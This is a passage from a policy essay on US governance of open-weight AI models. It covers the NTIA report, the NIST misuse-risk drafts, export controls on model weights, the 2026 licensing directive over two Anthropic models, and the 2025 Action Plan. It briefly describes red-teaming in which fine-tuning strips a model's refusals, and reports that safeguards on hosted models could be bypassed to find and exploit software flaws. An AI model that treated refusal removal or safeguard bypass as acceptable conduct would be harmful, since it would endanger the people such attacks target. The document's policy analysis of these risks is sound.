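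They would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

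NTIA advised against relying on size or computation alone to decide which models to watch. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users.

If the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, the government could act. The restrictions NTIA kept in reserve were:

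- requiring hosting sites to keep certain weights off their platforms
- giving the weights only to approved users
- allowing the public to use a model only as a hosted service
- requiring a license before release
- barring public access altogether, even through a hosted service.

Officials might do some of this under existing export-control law, though NTIA did not examine the legal authority in detail. They could also leave the model alone and address the harm in other ways, such as better phishing filters or controls on laboratory materials.

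NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its plan therefore depended on later decisions about staffing and funding.

### Whether the plan could have worked

The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the report's approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). But both supporters and opponents of restrictions on open weights could criticize that approach.

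People who worry most about misuse can object that monitoring does not bring back weights that are already public. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, wanted developers to offer restricted access first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a long enough period. His approach would require the developer to show that a release was reasonably safe, whereas NTIA's would require the government to show that it was dangerous.

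NTIA relies on the lag between closed and open models, which would let officials monitor the closed models and restrict a dangerous ability before open models acquire it. But the government would have to act within that lag, and its record was not encouraging. BIS had still not finished the reporting rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Officials could issue an export-control rule faster, but they would first have to agree that a threshold had been crossed.

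Even a fast government would miss some models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told NTIA that most AI tools for biological design were open models from academic laboratories. The objection to monitoring is strongest for these tools, because no closed models precede them from which officials could learn of a danger early. Testing before release would be the only safeguard. American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its models, whether they rely on monitoring or an immediate ban.

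Supporters of open models can object that once officials set a threshold for considering a ban, they will face pressure to impose one when a model reaches it, even if the model has harmed nobody. Before the report came out, Ball wrote that banning open models above a fixed level of computation or ability would take "a staggering level of government control" over how people use computers. Ball thought the burden of proof should fall on those who want such a ban.

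NTIA argues that crossing a threshold would only make officials consider a response, and that many of the responses don't involve the model. A frightened government could also rush to impose a ban without a threshold. But the worry about thresholds is reasonable, because restricting models is the only response listed in two cells of NTIA's grid.

The strongest evidence of harm tends to come after a model is released, so waiting for the proof Ball requires will usually mean allowing the first dangerous model to be released. Someone could accept that outcome for the benefits of openness, and Hyperdimensional at least treats it as a trade-off, faulting commenters who asked for "appropriate safeguards" without saying what they would give up.

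### What became of the recommendations

NTIA's recommendations were not binding, so Trump had none to repeal when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In a later order, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". But the study Biden ordered had advised against restricting open weights, and Trump kept to that advice but dropped much of the monitoring the study also recommended.

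| NTIA's recommendation | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not restrict the publication of weights for now | Kept by both administrations |
| Gather evidence from developers, by compulsion if appropriate | The reporting duty ended with Biden's order, and sharing is now voluntary |
| Have the government test leading models | Continued by CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute |
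| Track the gap between open and closed models | Partly covered by CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models |
| Set a threshold and possible responses for each risk | A classified benchmark covers hacking ability and leads to voluntary testing |
| Support openness, for example with subsidies | Taken much further by the 2025 Action Plan and federal research programs |

NTIA's main example of a subsidy, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot under Executive Order 14110. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch the pilot. NIST did some of the work on standards in its guidance on misuse.

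Nothing seems to have replaced the broad risk tracking that NTIA wanted from officials, which ranged from weapons to sexual imagery. The closest equivalent is the voluntary testing that Trump set up in June 2026, which could give the early warning about closed models that NTIA wanted. But NTIA also wanted some open models tested before release, and the framework for the new tests exempts them for now.

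## NIST guidance on managing misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which like NTIA was part of the Commerce Department, published draft advice for developers on 26 July 2024, four days before NTIA released its study of what the government should do about open weights. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) covers the risk that people will deliberately use a model to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon, break into computers or make sexual images of children. It does not cover accidents or problems such as bias.

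The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. The institute had an initial budget of $10 million and no direct regulatory power, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. The draft on misuse risk was the institute's first guidance document, according to Hogan Lovells' *NIST and NTIA publish key resources on AI risk management and safety*. The Commerce Department presented the draft's contents as "voluntary best practices".

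The advice might still have gained some force through the reporting duty. Section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110 told NIST to write guidelines on red-team testing, and companies were then supposed to report test results based on them. But NIST was still revising the document when Biden left office. It released a second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, which the draft cites as one of its legal bases.

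### The seven objectives

Both drafts have seven objectives. Each objective has practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documentation a developer can keep or share to show that it carried out the practices. The second draft, which the account below follows, has 20 practices.

The first objective is to identify potential misuse before training the model. The developer forecasts the model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are released models of similar ability. It then writes threat profiles, each naming a type of attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and which of those tasks the model would make easier. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The developer records the proxy models, the list of profiles, a risk assessment for each profile and, where possible, a comparison of earlier forecasts with what happened.

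The second step is planning. The developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards, explains why they should be adequate, and estimates the staff and time they will require. It also sets out in advance how it will decide whether to release the model. It should record specific steps to take if later tests show that the safeguards are too weak.

The third objective, protecting the model from unauthorized access, includes the words "if necessary" in its title. Developers assess who might steal the weights, including their own employees, and can hire testers to try to break in. They might then limit which employees have access to the weights, or require two people to act together to gain access. A company whose safety plan depends on keeping the weights secret should develop the model only if it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. It keeps a summary of its security measures and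 the evidence about that risk.

The fourth objective is to measure the risk. Developers should start with automated tests that need few resources, and move to more intensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should get the best performance they can out of the model, including by fine-tuning it, because an attacker would. A red team should then try to get past the safeguards, knowing at least as much about the model as an attacker could. The documentation should let someone else reproduce each capability test, and should state the red team's expertise, time and level of access.

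Fifth, the developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, assesses the remaining risk, and chooses how to release the model. The institute suggests leaving a "margin of safety" because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. The developer records its safeguards, the evidence that they work, and its reasons for going ahead with the release.

The sixth objective, monitoring and responding to misuse, has the most practices. It calls for developers to monitor the channels through which people get the model, prepare for incidents, and give employees and outsiders a way to report problems. Developers should also promise not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and pay rewards for flaws found. Most of the documentation for this objective is a written version of these policies.

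The last objective is disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report with each major version, share their methods with other companies, and pass verified cases of misuse to incident databases. They should also use the report to tell companies that build on the model what those companies need to do to manage misuse themselves.

### What the second draft changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Their complaints conflicted with one another. The SIIA, a trade group for software and information companies, argued that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well enough to follow some of the practices, and wanted NIST to label those "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

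The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for the guidance to also address networks of AI agents, where misuse of one model can affect the others, and to include a mechanism for tracking misuse after release. IAPS, a think tank, proposed reordering the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to incident review. The institute kept its order but added a diagram showing where each objective fits in that life cycle.

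The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the differences in wording support that claim.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match abilities to safeguards, considering the company's own tolerance for risk |
| Release | Go ahead "only when misuse risks are adequately managed"; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If the risk remains too high, decide whether to modify or delay |
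| Warning about published weights | In the main practices and an appendix | In an appendix |
| Staged release | Widen access gradually | Also consider a hosted service before publishing the weights |
| Misuse of published weights | Look for other ways to spot malicious patterns | Collect reports of misuse and work with hosting sites against copies meant for misuse |
| Last resort | Possibly "not develop the model at all" | Possibly delay development |

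The second draft gives open developers more practical advice, especially on using a hosted service first. The first draft's plainest statement of their problem was a warning, among the practices for deciding on a release, that sharing weights "can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse". The second draft's main text omits that warning, though its appendix still notes that a company has very few ways to reverse a release.

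NIST's summary emphasizes marginal risk, the test NTIA had used. In the first draft, NIST already told developers to compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use. The whole second draft is limited to marginal risk, the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". A company publishing a model much like those already available could therefore follow the guidance while doing fairly little.

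The appendix on chemical and biological weapons takes the same approach. Detailed threat profiles are mainly for models that may advance what malicious people can already do, and other developers can rely on simpler comparisons. An open-weight model could advance what these people can do even if it trails the best closed models. If the closed models have effective monitoring and the open one has none, its release gives a new ability to people whom the closed services would have blocked.

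The institute also added advice for eight groups besides the original developer. The two most relevant to open weights are sites that host models and people who adapt them. Hosting sites can forbid misuse in their terms of service, watch for it and report it. People who adapt a model can start from the developer's risk information and add their own safeguards. This helps a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its doctors, but it doesn't stop someone from fine-tuning the same model to remove its refusals. The advice for cloud companies is more limited and mostly concerns protecting weights from theft, although the institute also encourages developers to work with them to track incidents.

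The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the advice for these other groups. The revision therefore pleased at least one organization that favored stricter rules for AI, as well as supporters of open models.

Two long appendices apply the objectives to particular dangers. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute describes four ways of testing a model:

- automated question sets, which are quick to run at scale
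- practical tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol
- judgments by specialists who question the model
- uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help.

Laboratory uplift studies give the best evidence but cost the most. A developer that cannot afford one can compare its model with another that has already been tested in one. In the institute's example, the older model gave people enough help to make a virus, but the new model scores much lower on questions about laboratory problems. The developer might then conclude that the new model's risk is manageable.

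The cyber appendix groups the ways a model can help attackers under three headings: automation, which lets them attempt more attacks; attainment, which makes each attempt likelier to succeed; and accessibility, which lets more people try. It also explains that refusals are a weak defense here because someone looking for a flaw to exploit can ask for the same help as a programmer who wants to fix it.

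Much of the protective advice in both appendices assumes a hosted service, because filters, identity checks and different levels of access for different users all require the developer to control how people reach the model.

### Taking an open-weight release through the objectives

Suppose an American company plans to publish a 100-billion-parameter model that is good at writing software. The company and most of the numbers here are invented, but the steps come from the second draft.

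This company can forecast as well as any other. It studies earlier models and concludes that criminals could use the new one to automate work that takes up 20% of the time in a typical attack. The cyber appendix also uses the 20% figure in an example. If an attack takes 80% as long as before, attackers can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks in the same period, assuming perfect efficiency.

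That 25% increase would be the marginal risk if attackers had no AI now. Suppose they already use an open-weight model that saves them 12% of their time. They can then attempt 1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14 times as many attacks as without AI. The new model would raise that to 1.25 times, an increase of 10%. If such attacks now cost victims $500 million a year, the new model would add about $50 million. The institute warns that real effects may not be this regular, since additional targets may be harder to break into, or quicker attacks may attract more criminals.

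A developer should state in its plan which test results would stop it from publishing a model. The second draft of NIST's guidance no longer recommends a fixed threshold, but a threshold matters more for an open developer than for a closed one, which can withdraw a model if problems appear after release.

Protecting the weights from theft, the third objective, matters only until publication day.

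The company then tests the model on 100 programs with known flaws. The model helps exploit five with its refusals intact, and 60 after the testers fine-tune the refusals away. The result of five would be some indication of the risk if the company offered the model only as a hosted service with good controls on fine-tuning. If it releases the weights, it should plan around 60 and probably allow for more, because outsiders will have years to improve the model with better tools and further training. Red-teaming the safeguards is still useful, but mainly to learn how much time and money it takes to remove them.

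Some safeguards stay with the weights when people download them. The company can filter dangerous material out of the training data or use training methods that make refusals harder to remove, but neither is secure. According to the chemical and biological appendix, someone who steals the weights could fine-tune the model on the missing data. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. Filters around the model and bans on abusive users protect only the company's own hosted version.

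Staged release is the most useful option left. The company could offer the model as a hosted service for three months and give vetted security teams access first, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same help. The company can still withdraw the model during that time. According to the appendix, organizations are slow to install fixes and many old systems can no longer receive them, so a head start will not protect everyone. The company will also learn little from hosted users about what people will do once they can remove the model's refusals. After the three months, it must decide whether to publish the weights, which it cannot undo.

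After publishing the weights, the company can directly monitor use only on its own service. It can also read forums and security advisories for signs of misuse, ask hosting sites to remove harmful versions, and keep paying researchers who report flaws. But it cannot repair or withdraw copies that others hold, so what it learns will mostly help with its next model.

Disclosure, by contrast, becomes more valuable with open models, because everyone who runs the model is responsible for their own safeguards and can learn from the company's test results where the dangers are. But the company has to be more careful about how much detail it publishes. Unlike a closed developer, it can't fix a weakness in every copy before describing it, so publishing a way around its safeguards also shows people how to attack the copies already in use.

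### Too heavy or too weak

An open developer could fairly complain that the guidance favors its closed competitors. A company that hosts its model can satisfy the sixth objective by monitoring users and closing accounts, but an open developer can't, however harmless its model, and may look careless by comparison. The open developer may also be a university group with no money for laboratory studies or a paid red team. The institute concedes that "few techniques exist" for judging whether safeguards will hold up in the real world, which supports the SIIA's point about asking companies to follow unproven practices.

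Although the guidance is voluntary, agencies can write such standards into contracts, and a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If the reporting duty had survived, the guidance would also have shaped what companies told the government.

The second draft addresses much of the complaint. It says that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, and it recommends comparison with proxy models partly because this takes few resources. The guidance also adopts the order's minimum size threshold, which exempts smaller models. Developers whose open models resemble those already available would have only modest work left to do to follow the guidance.

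The opposite criticism is that a developer can follow every practice and still publish a dangerous model, because the company sets its own risk tolerance, judges its own evidence and makes the final decision. The first draft asked for a threshold and for outside experts as red-teamers, while the second mentions independence only as one factor to consider when choosing red-teamers. The size limit also excludes most of the image models used to make the sexual imagery that the guidance lists as a current harm.

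Experience since then suggests that advice alone changes little. Paskov and colleagues proposed a set of evaluation practices, and their 2026 review found that most families of open-weight models met none of them. The review shows that open developers do little testing when nobody requires it, but it does not measure compliance with NIST's guidance, because the practices were not NIST's.

The objection that the guidance is too weak is more serious for the few models that would give attackers new capabilities. A company cannot undo the publication of such a model, and the second draft leaves the decision to publish with the company, which has the most to gain from publishing. For other models, a shorter document would probably have served open developers better.

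### What became of the institute and the guidance

The second draft's comment period ran until 15 March 2025, almost two months into Trump's term, and organizations still treated the guidance as an active project. CDT (2025), a civil liberties group, sent comments, as did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (*NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025) and the Institute for Security and Technology (*Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, 2025).

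In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST. Slides from NIST (2025) describe CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

The change was smaller than the new name suggests. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the center's tasks still include developing security guidelines and identifying AI abilities that could threaten national security through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name."

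But CAISI was also given the job of assessing foreign AI systems and international competition, which led to its tests of Chinese models. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Misuse of American models by their own users could fit under secure deployment, but it was no longer listed separately.

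The center has since changed its name again. NIST's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, probably because of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. NASA is updating its communications because of that order, according to Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*, a page NASA revised in November 2026.

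NIST never issued a final version of AI 800-1. The institute's old guidelines page, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), lists it as "Second Public Draft", and the center's list of NIST news, which runs to late November 2026, shows no later draft. The center continued the series, and the same list includes AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, which reviews current practices and challenges after deployment.

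On 24 November 2026 the center published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which requests comments by 22 February 2027 on a new draft about uplift from super intelligence (SI). The center has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These publications address the measurement and incident-response parts of AI 800-1, but nothing on NIST's list replaces AI 800-1's advice on deciding whether to release a model.

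## Export controls on model weights and the exclusion for published models

NIST's advice let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. Export controls could have taken that decision away from them, and NTIA had listed such controls among the restrictions the government could impose later if needed. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS placed a new export control on the weights of some AI models, but excluded published weights.

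### How an export control works

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the magazine Reason, what an American company may send abroad under these rules depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user.

An exporter first checks BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology, which shows the countries to which each item needs an export license. The exporter then looks at the buyer, because a machine that can be sold to a foreign hospital without a license may need one if the customer is a foreign army. Some sales that would otherwise need a license qualify for a standing exception. If none applies, the exporter applies for a license and BIS decides, often starting from a published presumption of approval or denial.

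A company can export technology without shipping anything. Emailing a controlled design abroad is an export, and so is revealing it to a foreign engineer in California. The regulations treat the second case, which lawyers call a deemed export, as an export to the engineer's home country.

Some items fall outside the regulations. Their owners do not have to check where the items are going or who will use them, and they do not need a license from BIS.

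### The control on closed weights

The January rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mostly concerned advanced chips. It also added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covers the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's reporting duty, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Sending such weights to any other country required a license unless an exception applied. The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies and partners, and it required secure storage. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that the weights could not go to the most restricted group of countries at all.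 For an American developer with a model above the threshold, the rule worked out roughly like this:

| Where the weights would go | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| A secure data center in Germany, run by a German company | No license needed, under the exception |
| A secure data center in Brazil, run by an American company | No license needed, under the exception |
| A Brazilian company | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
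| A Chinese company | Effectively barred |

The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set strict storage conditions for model weights. The weights had to sit on machines that held no other organization's data, and any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, the interface requirement covered any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. By comparison, a 100-megabit home connection can download an open-weight model of that size in less than a day.

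BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. But it let permanent foreign employees of American and allied companies keep working with the weights, and it let approved data centers offer models through an API. Commerce took the opposite position on both in June 2026.

### Why published weights fell outside it

The American developer could instead post its weights on Hugging Face, where anyone may download them and pass them on. Until the upload, the weights are unpublished technology and 4E091 covers them.

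The upload falls under section 734.7 of the regulations, which treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish, according to Stanford University's *Publicly Available*. Published technology is not subject to the regulations, regardless of the control list, the destination or the end user. The Brazilian company that would probably not have received a license can therefore download the weights, as can a Chinese military laboratory.

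In the rule itself, BIS limited 4E091 to unpublished weights and ended the security guidelines for data centers by stating that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Because this statement covers only intentional publication, it excludes thefts and leaks.

The legal definition of "published" differs slightly from the everyday idea of an open model. If a developer lets people download the weights but forbids them to share the file, it has restricted further dissemination, so on a literal reading the model is not published.

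The control also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. For example, if someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, 4E091 would no longer have covered a weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. This is close to NTIA's marginal-risk test, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. At first the provision had no effect, because nobody knew of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

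The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded open weights from the rule partly because closed models had historically been more advanced. Controlling closed models therefore covered the models most likely to help with the dangers BIS named when it announced the rule, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks.

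The first reason weakened within days. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the National Security Policy Center (2025) describes it as matching or beating top closed models on several benchmarks. R1's training compute was far below the 10^26 threshold.

### The argument over the exclusion

Critics think the exclusion defeats the purpose of the control. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes the rule for covering only a narrow class of models and leaving out most open development. The National Security Policy Center makes a similar criticism about open-weight models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and wants policymakers to look for ways to regulate weight transfers.

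The rule also gave developers a reason to publish their weights. A developer that could not get a license to send its weights to one company in Brazil could lawfully publish them for everyone in the world, including people in China. Publishing a strong model could also free the developer's weaker closed models from the control. Few companies that sell access to a model would give it away just to avoid a license, but the incentive could matter to a company that was undecided about publishing or whose foreign customers wanted their own copies.

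Defenders of the exclusion reply that nobody can license public information in practice, because a license depends on knowing who the recipient is. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy "the core of open access", according to an article on blanket software export bans in Just Security. The article adds that such controls do little about misuse inside the United States. The newsletter From the New World argued for undoing the diffusion rule but praised its exemption for published models, because poorer countries need models that are cheap and easy to adapt.

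This reply works well against licensing downloads but less well against controlling uploads, because BIS would not have to check millions of users if it could stop one company from posting the file. One milder option than a ban is to require developers of open models to reduce the risks to acceptable levels. An article in Tech Policy Press argued for this, while calling a ban a terrible idea.

A control on the upload raises the free speech question more directly, because publishing would require the government's permission. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the published exclusion as broadly reflecting First Amendment values of free access to information. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein successfully challenged export restrictions on encryption software on First Amendment grounds. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read,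 whereas weights are numbers produced by training that hardly anyone can read. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

The exclusion is also only a regulation, and BIS has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are certain files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. BIS could try to add model weights to those exceptions without Congress, and a court would then have to decide whether BIS had exceeded its legal authority.

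The practical case against controlling uploads of model weights is stronger than the legal one. Chinese developers are unlikely to ask BIS for permission to publish, so an American control would mainly reduce users' choice of American models. A control would make more sense for a model with a dangerous ability that no existing open model has.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

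The formal repeal seems to have lagged behind the announcement. The official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) links the rule to a planned action titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". More than a year later, in June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the administration's position as non-enforcement.

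The withdrawal did not directly affect open-weight models because the rule had never covered them. It removed only the license requirement for closed models above the 10^26 threshold.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use them. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents.

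Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The document was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it needs a license for something the published rules may not restrict. Commerce has fairly regularly used these unpublished letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered every foreign national, which Just Security called unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter stretched laws on transfers of sensitive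 technology to cover the mere use of a model.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require licenses for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the models' reported hacking ability but does not obviously justify restricting a user in Canada.

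The harder problem was whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

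Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from a finished program, which an engineer can do with enough work. The regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. Distillation seems a better reason to control bulk use by suspicious accounts than to block every foreign user.

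Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Three days later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, in the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

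Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government had also obtained changes to the safeguards, so the episode can equally be read as crude bargaining that worked.

Either way, Commerce could not have done the same to an open-weight model after its release. Anthropic held the only authorized copies of Fable and Mythos, so it could switch them off, strengthen the safeguards and turn them back on within three weeks. If Lutnick had sent the letter to a company that had already published its weights, the company could have closed its hosted service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working. The regulations also would not have covered those weights.

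The case for applying export controls is stronger for model weights than for hosted access, because giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. However, the regulations no longer cover that technology once it is published. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have tried to use the exclusion for published technology, since so many people had access to its software. That argument looks weak because the public had received only the models' answers.

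### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The regulations and the two episodes above point to several places where an identifiable company could still refuse to supply something.

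| Chokepoint | Stage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Before training, and later for running large models | Buyers can evade controls, and small models need few chips |
| Cloud computing for foreign developers | Before the weights exist | Developers can use providers outside American control |
| Transfers of unpublished weights | Until release | BIS stopped enforcing 4E091 before compliance was due |
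| Access to hosted models | Before a rival distills them | BIS may lack the legal power |
| The upload itself | At release | The published exclusion and possibly the First Amendment |
| American help for particular foreign users | After release | Users may not need any help |

The most direct way to restrict a model before release would be a new control on unpublished weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical thresholds for worrying models and place any model above them in category 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Unlike a private letter to one company, this would let every developer know which models were controlled. It could also restrict sharing early copies with foreign partners during testing. BIS would probably have to amend section 734.7 too, to stop developers from publishing the weights afterwards.

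Controls on hosted access matter for open weights because a foreign laboratory can distill a closed American model and publish the weights of the resulting model. The diffusion rule left API access unrestricted, and the June directive tried to restrict it under a legal theory that no court had endorsed. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer legal basis for restricting access, but BIS would still have to distinguish a laboratory collecting millions of answers from an ordinary foreign customer.

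Once a model's weights are published, BIS can restrict the chips and services used with the model but not the model itself. An American company that adapted a published model for Chinese military intelligence could still break the law, because BIS restricts Americans' support for such users even when the item involved is not subject to export controls. Chip controls also give BIS some influence over who can run the largest models at scale, but very little over who can run a model on a laptop.

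## The 2025 turn to promotion and the AI Action Plan

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop its control on closed weights, White House officials were already writing a plan to encourage open-weight models. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his senior advisers 180 days to plan how to do so, but it did not mention open weights.

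### How the White House wrote the plan

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) credits the AI Action Plan to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. Two less senior advisers were also involved. Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Dean Ball, who had argued against a ban during NTIA's 2024 consultation, joined OSTP in April 2025 and drafted much of the text.

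In February, OSTP asked the public for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Comments were due by 15 March and could run to 15 pages on any AI policy topic. "Open source development" was one of about twenty suggested topics, whereas NTIA's 2024 request had dealt with open weights alone. The White House (2025) announced in April that the new request had drawn more than 10,000 comments. That was roughly 30 times as many as NTIA received.

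Many companies and research bodies praised open-source AI in their comments, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reported that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, wanted clarity on exporting open-source AI, a concern OpenAI had also raised. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, backed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in joint comments with the Open Forum for AI. Critics of open models worried about misuse and security, according to FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025).

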